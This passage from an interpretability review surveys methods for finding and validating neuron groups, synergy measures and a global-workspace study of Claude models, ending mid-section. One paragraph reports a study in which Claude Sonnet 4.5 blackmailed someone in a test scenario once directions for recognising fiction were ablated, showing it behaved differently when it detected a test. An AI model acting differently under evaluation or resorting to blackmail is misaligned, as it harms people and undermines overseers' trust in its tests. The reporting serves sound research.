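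They also ran the procedure on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 gave both correct answers on 77% of the language pairs, but on only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually gave the same answer for both inputs. Overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. The prompts and the method alone therefore do not produce the full pattern.

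But GPT-2 is an imperfect control. It has only about 37,000 MLP neurons, so 0.1% is about 37 neurons per task, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. It also differs from the other models in size and training, not only in ability. A large model from early in its training, before it could do the tasks, would be a closer comparison.

The prompt format is another possible explanation that these controls don't fully exclude. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. The model can answer by choosing between the two labels in the examples, such as "absorbs" and "reflects". A neuron that helps choose between labels could score highly on all seven tasks without doing anything specific to physics. Writing tasks from all four domains in one template would test this.

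Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors that of the human brain, where separate networks support these four kinds of thinking. They acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner, so the match between tasks and brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

### A study that found little localisation

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, reached a different conclusion. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, seven in each layer, whether or not an intervention has shown that they have a function. They studied Llama 2 and two related models with about 7 billion parameters, and linked skills to matrices through datasets:

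1. They listed 53 cognitive skills in four categories: memory and attention, planning and reasoning, language, and social cognition.
2. ChatGPT 3.5 read up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and marked the skills that each question required.
3. For each dataset, a pruning program deleted the weights that seemed least important for answering its questions.
4. A matrix's importance for a dataset was the share of its weights that survived, multiplied by one minus the change in accuracy. If 80% survived and accuracy changed by 10 percentage points, the importance was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
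5. To link a skill to a matrix, the researchers multiplied the matrix's importance for each dataset by the number of questions there that needed the skill, and added up the results.

They then used the Louvain algorithm to group skills that relied on the same matrices. The groups matched the four categories no better than chance, with adjusted Rand indices between about −0.05 and 0.08. However, communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills, so the skills were not spread evenly over the network.

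In a second test, Bhandari and colleagues trained only the matrices in one community, using datasets that matched its skills. Accuracy was no better than when they trained a random set of the same size, and training all the matrices worked best. They conclude that skills in these models are distributed and only weakly localised, and compare this organisation to the brains of birds and small mammals.

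Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of components. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 0.1% of them is about 352 neurons, or 11 per layer if spread evenly. If arithmetic and social reasoning used two separate sets of this size, each set would account for only 0.1% of the weights in any MLP matrix, and the matrices would look almost equally important for both. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four domains concentrated in the same middle and late layers. A study of whole matrices would probably miss this kind of specialisation.

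A minimal pair isolates one difference, while an exam question may require reading, memory and reasoning together. If ChatGPT labels the same questions as requiring two skills, those skills get the same links to matrices, whatever happens inside the network. The resulting groups of skills therefore partly reflect how ChatGPT labels questions.

The training test also differs from ablation in that it measures where a model can learn to do better, which may not be where it already does the task. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, training in many different places could improve the same answer. The random sets were also very similar to the communities, since each replacement matrix was the same type as the one it replaced and came from only one or two layers away.

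Both findings could therefore be true, with specialised neurons inside matrices that serve many skills. But neither group tried its method on the other's models, so the different findings might also come from differences between the models.

### Overlap and shared function

Two measures can disagree even within one study. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared five tasks that involve the form of language, such as grammar, with five that involve using it, such as reasoning and recalling facts. They searched five models for each task's circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that preserves the model's behaviour on the task.

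Circuits for language tasks overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and factual tasks, as one would expect if the model had a separate language module. But circuits for different language tasks also overlapped little with each other, which counts against a single module. The researchers then tested how well one task's circuit performed a different task when activity in the rest of the network was replaced with activity from other inputs. In this test, language circuits did better on other language tasks than on reasoning and factual tasks.

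These results are compatible because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits of 100 connections share 10, their Jaccard index is 10/190, or about 5%. But if those 10 carry most of the relevant information, either circuit might still do much of the other's task. To find out whether two tasks share a mechanism, an analyst should therefore count shared connections and also test each circuit on the other's task, as Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues did.

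### The choice of tasks limits the result

The main weakness of this approach is that it can only find modules for tasks someone has chosen. None of the 46 tasks involves copying a name or completing a common phrase, so the groups that Shilov and colleagues found for these functions could not have appeared as domains. Han and colleagues also excluded tasks that a model often got wrong, so their analysis leaves out whatever produces those errors.

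The choice of tasks also affects how separate the modules look. Han and colleagues mostly use tasks that isolate one kind of reasoning, though they give the example of predicting the end of a detective novel, which can require logic, knowledge of people's motives and an understanding of bullet trajectories. If they had added many mixed tasks like this, some might have shared neurons with two or three domains, and the boundaries between clusters might have blurred. If they had used several tasks for each of ten narrower abilities, the same method might have suggested ten modules.

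Researchers can rely less on such categories by predicting how much two tasks should overlap from something they can measure independently. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) does this for subject-verb agreement in 57 languages and reports that languages with more similar syntax share more units. The researchers still had to choose agreement as the task, but the result doesn't depend on sorting the languages into a fixed number of groups.

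## Checking that a group is not an artefact

A search for groups nearly always returns some, whatever the network's structure. Clustering algorithms divide any graph they receive, and a language model asked to label a group will usually produce a label. The five checks below help distinguish real groups from artefacts of the method. Doing them in order saves work, since there is little point in studying how a network compensates for losing a group if an untrained network would have yielded the same group.

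### Run the method on an untrained network

An untrained network has learned nothing, so any pattern the method finds there comes from the text, the architecture or the method. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each model and of several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance.

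The next test measured how well a language model could explain the features. The model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description. It then had to use the description to tell examples with the right tokens marked from examples with the wrong ones marked. The scores for trained and randomised networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. In a further control, each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

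The control suggests an explanation. In a randomised network, a given token still starts from the same vector each time, so a feature can detect that token. Random weights need not destroy this structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same activations z₁ and z₂. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers" in texts about a tennis club, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe, but it detects a word rather than a meaning.

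Heap and colleagues could still distinguish the trained networks from the randomised ones with another measure, the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, suggesting more complex features, but randomised models showed no such increase with depth. An average score can therefore hide a difference that a better-chosen measure shows.

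The result doesn't hold everywhere. Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and in work on chess, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders learn anything from training.

A related control is to randomise the method instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that had some parts held at or near their random starting values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features.

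To check groups this way, an analyst should run the whole procedure, from scoring to clustering, on a randomised copy of the network. The analyst should then compare the number of groups, their sizes and how well their labels fit, rather than losses in task accuracy, because an untrained network has no task accuracy to lose. Shuffling neurons between groups, as Shilov and colleagues did, tests whether membership matters but not whether training produced the groups. A weaker trained model, such as GPT-2 in the study by Han and colleagues, is only a partial substitute for the randomised copy.

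### Repeat it with another random seed

Many methods start from random numbers, which a program generates from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same MLP layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They gave each autoencoder 32,768 features, used the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed.

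The features come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The researchers counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

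By this standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, although its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Each run therefore misses some features that a person could interpret. The most rarely active features were the least likely to recur, which makes it harder to find the cause of a rare behaviour.

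How much the features depend on the seed varies with the method. Overlap between seeds fell as the researchers added features to the dictionary and rose with longer training. Older autoencoders, which use a ReLU and penalise total activation, agreed more across seeds than newer TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier studies reported over 90% agreement for small ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

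Groups of features have the same problem. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of recurring, all six members of a group would recur with a probability of 0.42⁶, or about 0.5%. The true chance is probably higher, because related features may tend to recur together, but comparing membership is still too strict a test. Since two groups with different members may have the same effect, a better test is to ablate the groups from both runs on the same prompts and compare how the next-token distributions change.

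When an analyst clusters the same neurons more than once, the sample of prompts and the algorithm's random choices can change, but the neurons do not, so comparing a group's members between runs is a fair test. If a second run returns five of the original six neurons and one new one, the two groups share five of seven distinct neurons, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.71. The analyst should also confirm that the runs used different random seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used one seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection, so an apparent match between layers may partly reflect their common starting point.

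### Look for another explanation that fits equally well

A group may reappear with every seed and still be only one of many that would pass the same tests, a problem called non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied it in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

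They first listed all circuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. A circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total across the circuits.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a part of the network that carries it out. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidate algorithms by changing an intermediate value in each, making the corresponding change in the network and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

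As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

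Some of the circuits counted probably differ only in connections that don't matter. If three extra connections make no difference to a working circuit's answer, including or excluding each of them gives 2³ = 8 "different" circuits. But this can't explain why two different algorithms both fit perfectly. These are toy networks with a single simple task, and a language model that does thousands of things may allow fewer alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in large models, but argue that someone would have to show this.

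They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour, so it doesn't matter if other explanations work too. This is reasonable for an analyst who wants to suppress one behaviour on familiar inputs, but much less reassuring when the inputs change, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on new ones. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Stricter versions of causal abstraction, which compare an algorithm's states with the network's, might exclude only some of the remaining candidates.

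An analyst can compare two explanations of a group by looking for an input on which their predictions differ. The six neurons in Llama that act after "an" might promote words that start with a vowel letter, or words that start with a vowel sound. "Hour" starts with a consonant letter but a vowel sound, while "university" starts with a vowel letter but a consonant sound. If removing the neurons lowers the probability of "hour" more than that of "university", sound is the better explanation. To look for rival groups, the analyst can exclude the original members, repeat the search and see whether another group passes the same tests.

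### Test for compensation

A group can also fail a test even though it affects the output. Suppose the output is 1 if component A or component B is present, and 0 if both are missing (a logical OR). Removing only one of them changes nothing, as with the redundant neurons that act after "an".

It matters whether B was active all along or became active only because A was missing. To find out, the analyst can remove A while holding B at the activation it had in the intact network:

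| | Remove A | Remove A and hold B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are always active | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is active only when A is missing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, A does all the work in normal use and B is a backup.

Language models contain backups of this kind. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely token. They then ablated the layer and measured how far the score fell.

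In most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers and so would be expected to lower the score by at least as much. After attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

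An earlier study of GPT-2 suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout.

Removing a component can have little effect even if no other component has taken over its role, as the response of the late MLP layers shows. If a component adds 2 to a token's score and a later layer always cancels that contribution, removing the component also removes the cancellation, and the score stays the same.

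*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text in several model families. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that isn't lost when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes raised the score. A fixed correction, such as adding 70% to every measured effect, would therefore be wrong.

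Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the running total by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 even though no other component has reacted. Holding the divisor at its original value removes this difference.

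More recent work finds cancellation even without an ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, which is far from chance, since similarities between random vectors in a space with 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.016.

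The pattern also passes the first check, since it was absent early in training. In the open model OLMo 7B, it had not appeared after 5% of training but was visible after 21%. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output tended to point in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this directly.

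If a group seems unimportant, the analyst should record what later layers contribute before and after the ablation. If a component's contribution grows, the analyst should then remove that component together with the group. Testing only pairs can still miss a function with three copies, because removing any two causes no loss.

### Try the method on a system whose design is known

Nobody has the correct list of modules in a language model, so the checks so far can expose errors but can't confirm that a method gives the right answer. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore proposed applying popular neuroscience methods to a classical microprocessor. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, and researchers can run any experiment on it.

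Lesion studies, in which researchers damage a part and see what stops working, can mislead them about what the part does. In a simplified case, a processor runs three games, and only one of them uses subtraction. Destroying a transistor in the subtraction circuit stops that game and leaves the other two running. But calling it "the transistor for that game" would be wrong, because it handles one small step of subtraction for any program that needs it. Destroying a transistor in the processor's clock stops all three games, but the researcher learns nothing about how any of them works.

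Ablating neurons carries the same risk. If ablating a group harms only social reasoning among the tasks tested, the group may still perform some general operation that the other tasks didn't require. Testing more varied tasks makes the analyst less likely to mistake a general operation for a social one. To learn what the group computes, the analyst also has to vary its inputs and record its outputs, as an engineer would with the subtraction circuit.

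Synthetic data with a known structure can expose a method's weaknesses, as a test by Korznikov and colleagues shows. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all directions were equally common, a popular type of autoencoder called BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. The TopK type recovered 99.9% of the directions.

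When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three types recovered at most 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A method can therefore pass on an easy known system and fail on a harder one. TopK did best here but was less stable across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, so agreement between runs does not guarantee accuracy.

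To test a search that groups neurons, the analyst can generate artificial importance lists with planted groups, including small, rare and overlapping ones, and count how many the search finds. Missing them would be a strong reason to distrust the method, but finding them would be weaker evidence that it works, because a real network may have a structure that nobody thought to plant.

### Signs of trouble and likely causes

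| Sign of trouble | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An untrained network gives similar groups and scores | The method detects patterns in the text or the architecture |
| Another seed gives groups with different members and different effects | The search has many equally good solutions, or too little data |
| Another seed gives different members but the same effects | The method can divide the same mechanism in several ways |
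| A rival group or algorithm passes the same tests | The tests are too weak to separate them, or the network has several copies of the mechanism |
| Removing a group does little, and a later component contributes more | The later component is a backup |
| Removing a group does little, and a later layer subtracts less | The later layer was cancelling the group's contribution |
| The effect grows when the analyst fixes the normalisation divisor | Rescaling was hiding part of the loss |
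| A group seems specific to one task until the analyst adds new tasks | The group performs an operation that several tasks need |
| The search misses rare groups in artificial data | The method favours common patterns |

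## Measuring how groups work together

A network's output depends on what its modules pass to each other and how later layers combine it, so a list of modules and their functions is not enough to determine what the network does. After "She ate an", one group of components promotes words that start with a vowel, and other components promote foods. Both promote "apple", while only the vowel group promotes "idea" and only the food components promote "bread".

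The contributions of different modules can add up. In other cases, the effect of one module depends on what another is doing, which a description of either module alone would leave out. Researchers can study such combinations by measuring how much information components carry together and separately, or by looking for a common format that many parts of the network read and write.

### Redundant and synergistic information

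In information theory, the mutual information I(A; Y) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the variable A reduces uncertainty about the variable Y. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose a network has to produce a one-bit answer Y, which is 0 and 1 equally often. If components A and B both copy Y, each provides 1 bit of information about it, but together they still provide only 1 bit, because their information is redundant.

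Now suppose A and B are independent random bits and the answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

| A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is 0 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, so A alone provides 0 bits of information about Y, and so does B. Together, A and B determine Y and provide 1 bit of synergistic information. An analyst who measured each component separately would find no information about Y.

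Ablation has the opposite weakness. Ablating components one at a time can miss redundant ones, such as the neurons that promote vowels. But it does reveal that A matters in the exclusive-or, because setting A to 0 makes the answer wrong half the time. Analysts therefore need both kinds of measurement.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that components carry about a target into separate parts, a method now called partial information decomposition. For two components, the parts satisfy

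I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

I(A; Y) = redundant + unique to A

I(B; Y) = redundant + unique to B

An older measure, co-information, equals I(A; Y) + I(B; Y) − I(A, B; Y). For uniformly random bits, it is 1 when A and B are both copies of Y, and −1 when A and B are independent and Y is their exclusive-or. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that co-information is the redundancy minus the synergy, so the two can cancel. For example, if Y consists of one bit that A and B both copy and a second bit that is the exclusive-or of another bit in A and another in B, co-information is 0, even though there is one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy.

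### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this idea to attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also applied it to the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are subnetworks, and the model uses only some of them for each token.

Their procedure had four steps:

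1. They gave each model 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue, and had it generate 100 tokens in response to each.
2. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which gave one number per head per token.
3. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much the two numbers at one token revealed about the two numbers at the next. They split this into parts with an extension of partial information decomposition that handles change over time. As synergy, they counted information that was synergistic at both tokens, and as redundancy, information that was redundant at both.
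4. They averaged each head's values over all its pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. A head ranked 900th from the bottom for synergy and 200th for redundancy would score 700.

Heads in the middle layers had the highest scores, while heads in early and late layers were mostly redundant. The experts in DeepSeek showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

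The researchers then ablated heads in order from most to least synergistic. This changed the next-token distributions more, measured by KL divergence, than ablating heads in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they disrupted the most synergistic quarter and least when they disrupted the most redundant one.

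These results show that the high-scoring heads matter, but synergy may not be the reason. The high-scoring heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all depths. Middle-layer heads could be more important for some other reason. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layers would be a better test.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, training the synergistic half gave the best results on mathematics problems. Over five runs per condition, its average accuracy was about 1.4 standard deviations above that of the random half and 5.0 above that of the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the three conditions did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez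 and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which could happen anywhere in the network. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the two kinds of training used different datasets.

The length of a head's output is a crude summary of what it passes on, because a head that writes "Texas" into the residual stream can produce a vector of the same length as one that writes "Ohio". High synergy therefore means that the lengths of two heads' outputs are jointly informative about their later lengths. It doesn't show that the network combines two pieces of content. The study also left out the MLPs, where researchers have found most of the neuron groups described so far.

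### The cost of measuring combinations

A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, about 178 million sets of three, and about 10³⁰⁸ possible groups of any size. Each added head doubles the number of possible groups.

The number of parts in the decomposition grows even faster. Two components require 4 parts, three require 18, four require 166, five require 7,579, and six require about 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, consider the full calculation intractable for six or more. They note that the synergistic-core study therefore rests on pairs. (Rosas is an author of both papers.)

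Measuring only pairs can miss synergy within larger groups. For example, the answer might be 1 if an odd number of three independent random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two of the bits would then give no information about the answer, while all three determine it.

Riedl and Rosas describe a test that requires less computation and works for groups of any size. The analyst chooses a summary variable, such as a group's total activation, and measures how well its current value predicts its next one, then subtracts the information that each component alone provides about that next value. A positive result indicates synergy. However, the test subtracts redundant information once for every component that provides it. If ten components each provide the same bit, it subtracts 10 bits, so the result can be negative even when synergy is present.

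Even for two components, the decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations. Researchers therefore need an extra rule for one part, usually redundancy, and the result depends on which rule they choose. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y).

This rule can give redundancy even when components share no information. Suppose the target Y is two independent bits, and A copies one while B copies the other. The components share nothing and don't interact, so each should have 1 bit of unique information. But I(A; Y) and I(B; Y) are both 1 bit, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy. The equations then leave no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

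Williams and Beer's original rule gives the same answer here. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this rule is not a fully satisfactory measure of redundancy and proposes a replacement. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) adds that keeping every part non-negative is surprisingly hard with as few as three components, and that a negative amount of information is hard to interpret. According to Riedl and Rosas, many of the proposed rules agree in practice, but some of the requirements behind them are incompatible, so no rule is best for every purpose.

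Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's rule in their methods for finding the synergistic core, while Riedl and Rosas say that they used the smaller-of-two rule. Under either rule, two heads that each follow their own predictable pattern could look synergistic without interacting. Repeating the analysis with a rule that handles this case correctly would show how much of the core remains.

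### A shared set of representations

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, suggests a way to study how parts work together without testing every combination. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation, and a workspace with limited capacity makes selected information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

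They started from representations that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final vector, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(vector at this layer)

Combining J with the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25.

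Averaging removes effects that occur only in a particular context, but it can also remove synergistic effects. In the exclusive-or of A and B, raising A raises the answer when B is 0 and lowers it when B is 1, so the average effect of A is zero. An important representation could be missing from the J-space if its effect depends on another representation in this way.

The researchers tested for three structural signatures of a workspace:

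- **A band of layers.** The J-space had meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Before that, the readings were mostly noise, and after it, they mainly reflected the next token. The researchers also fed the model mixtures of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% onwards the activation usually settled near one country or the other.
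- **Limited capacity.** About 25 directions were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Many of them named related things. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across the workspace layers.
- **Broadcasting.** MLPs amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads also copied them between positions. Ablating these heads reduced how often the model reported a concept that the researchers had inserted into its activations, from 54% to 9%. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce it.

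To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers swapped one concept for another and left the rest of the activation unchanged:

| Task | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" | spider to ant | "8" becomes "6" |
| 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step | the step to another of the same kind | the answer follows the swap in 70% of cases |
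| 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers | the subject to another of the same kind | 76 of 192 answers follow the swap, or 101 at double strength |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | the model answers "French" |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | the model continues in Spanish |

The swap between France and China was the same whether the question was about the capital, the language or the continent. This supports the idea that several mechanisms read one shared representation. But nearly half of the 192 swaps failed even at double strength, most often those involving numbers. The directions may represent numbers poorly, or the model may process numbers elsewhere.

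The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that these directions affect the model's reports. Their role in unstated steps is more informative. To test this role, the researchers built separate representations of such steps from average activations and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, although that part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the J-space.

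The effects were also selective. When the researchers changed the model's representation of a line's length from the forties to the sixties, the model output a character count of "65" instead of "46", but it still broke the line in the same place. Since the change did alter the count, its failure to move the line break suggests that the model uses a different mechanism for line breaks.

A broader ablation removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In its strongest form, this reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step to near zero. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a text. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

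Swaps and ablations can also reveal unstated reasons for a model's behaviour. In a test scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone, it did so in none of 180 runs. After the researchers ablated directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model had not resorted to blackmail, though it still declined in most runs after the ablation.

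Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic published his commentary in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues).

The synergistic core and the J-space both lie mainly in the middle layers, but this doesn't show that they are the same. The synergistic core consists of heads whose output strengths are jointly informative, while the J-space consists of directions with a consistent effect on words. Ranking one model's heads by synergy and by how well they broadcast the J-space would test whether the two overlap.

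### Information flow and consciousness

The broadcasting, swap and ablation findings show where the network holds information, which parts use it and what changes when someone alters it. The synergy scores measure statistical dependence between components. None of these results settles whether a language model is conscious.

Gurnee and colleagues, who take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, found that ablating part of the J-space made the model describe its own processing more mechanically. The same ablation also flattened its descriptions of other people's experiences, such as those of someone waiting for bad news. This shows that the J-space supports a way of writing about experience, which the model could use whether or not it has experiences.

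Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, are more willing to draw a connection. They helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, which holds that being conscious of something simply means that information about it has entered the workspace. On this view, evidence of a workspace is evidence of some degree of consciousness. They still see important differences between transformers and brains. In the brain, feedback loops sustain the workspace's contents, while information in a transformer passes through the layers only once per token. They also think it unproven that information enters the J-space in the sudden, all-or-nothing way seen in brains, although the mixed country names gave some evidence of this.

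Someone who rejects the theory could accept every measurement and conclude that a workspace isn't enough for consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect some critics to go further and treat the result as a refutation, arguing that Claude has a workspace but obviously lacks experience. The disagreement is about what consciousness requires, so more precise measurements of information flow alone would not resolve it.

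## Testing whether a simpler description preserves behaviour

A description such as "the model finds the state, then the state's capital" replaces billions of multiplications with two steps. Necessity and sufficiency tests can show which components matter, but not whether those two steps describe what the components do. Researchers have proposed two ways to justify such a description. Causal abstraction requires the description to predict the effects of changing the network's internal state. Coarse-graining with a stated error sets a limit on how much the discarded detail can change the output.

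### Causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat both the network and the simpler description as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An analyst intervenes on a variable by replacing its rule, usually with a fixed value, and then recomputes everything that depends on it.

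The analyst also needs a translation that turns the full state of the network into values for the account's few variables, and a way to match interventions on one with interventions on the other. The account is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention in the chosen set,

translation(network after the intervention) = account after the matching intervention

For a simpler description to preserve a network's behaviour, intervening on the network and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the network first and then making the corresponding intervention on the summary. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't check this, because it compares only outputs, without any intervention.

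### Swapping a partial sum

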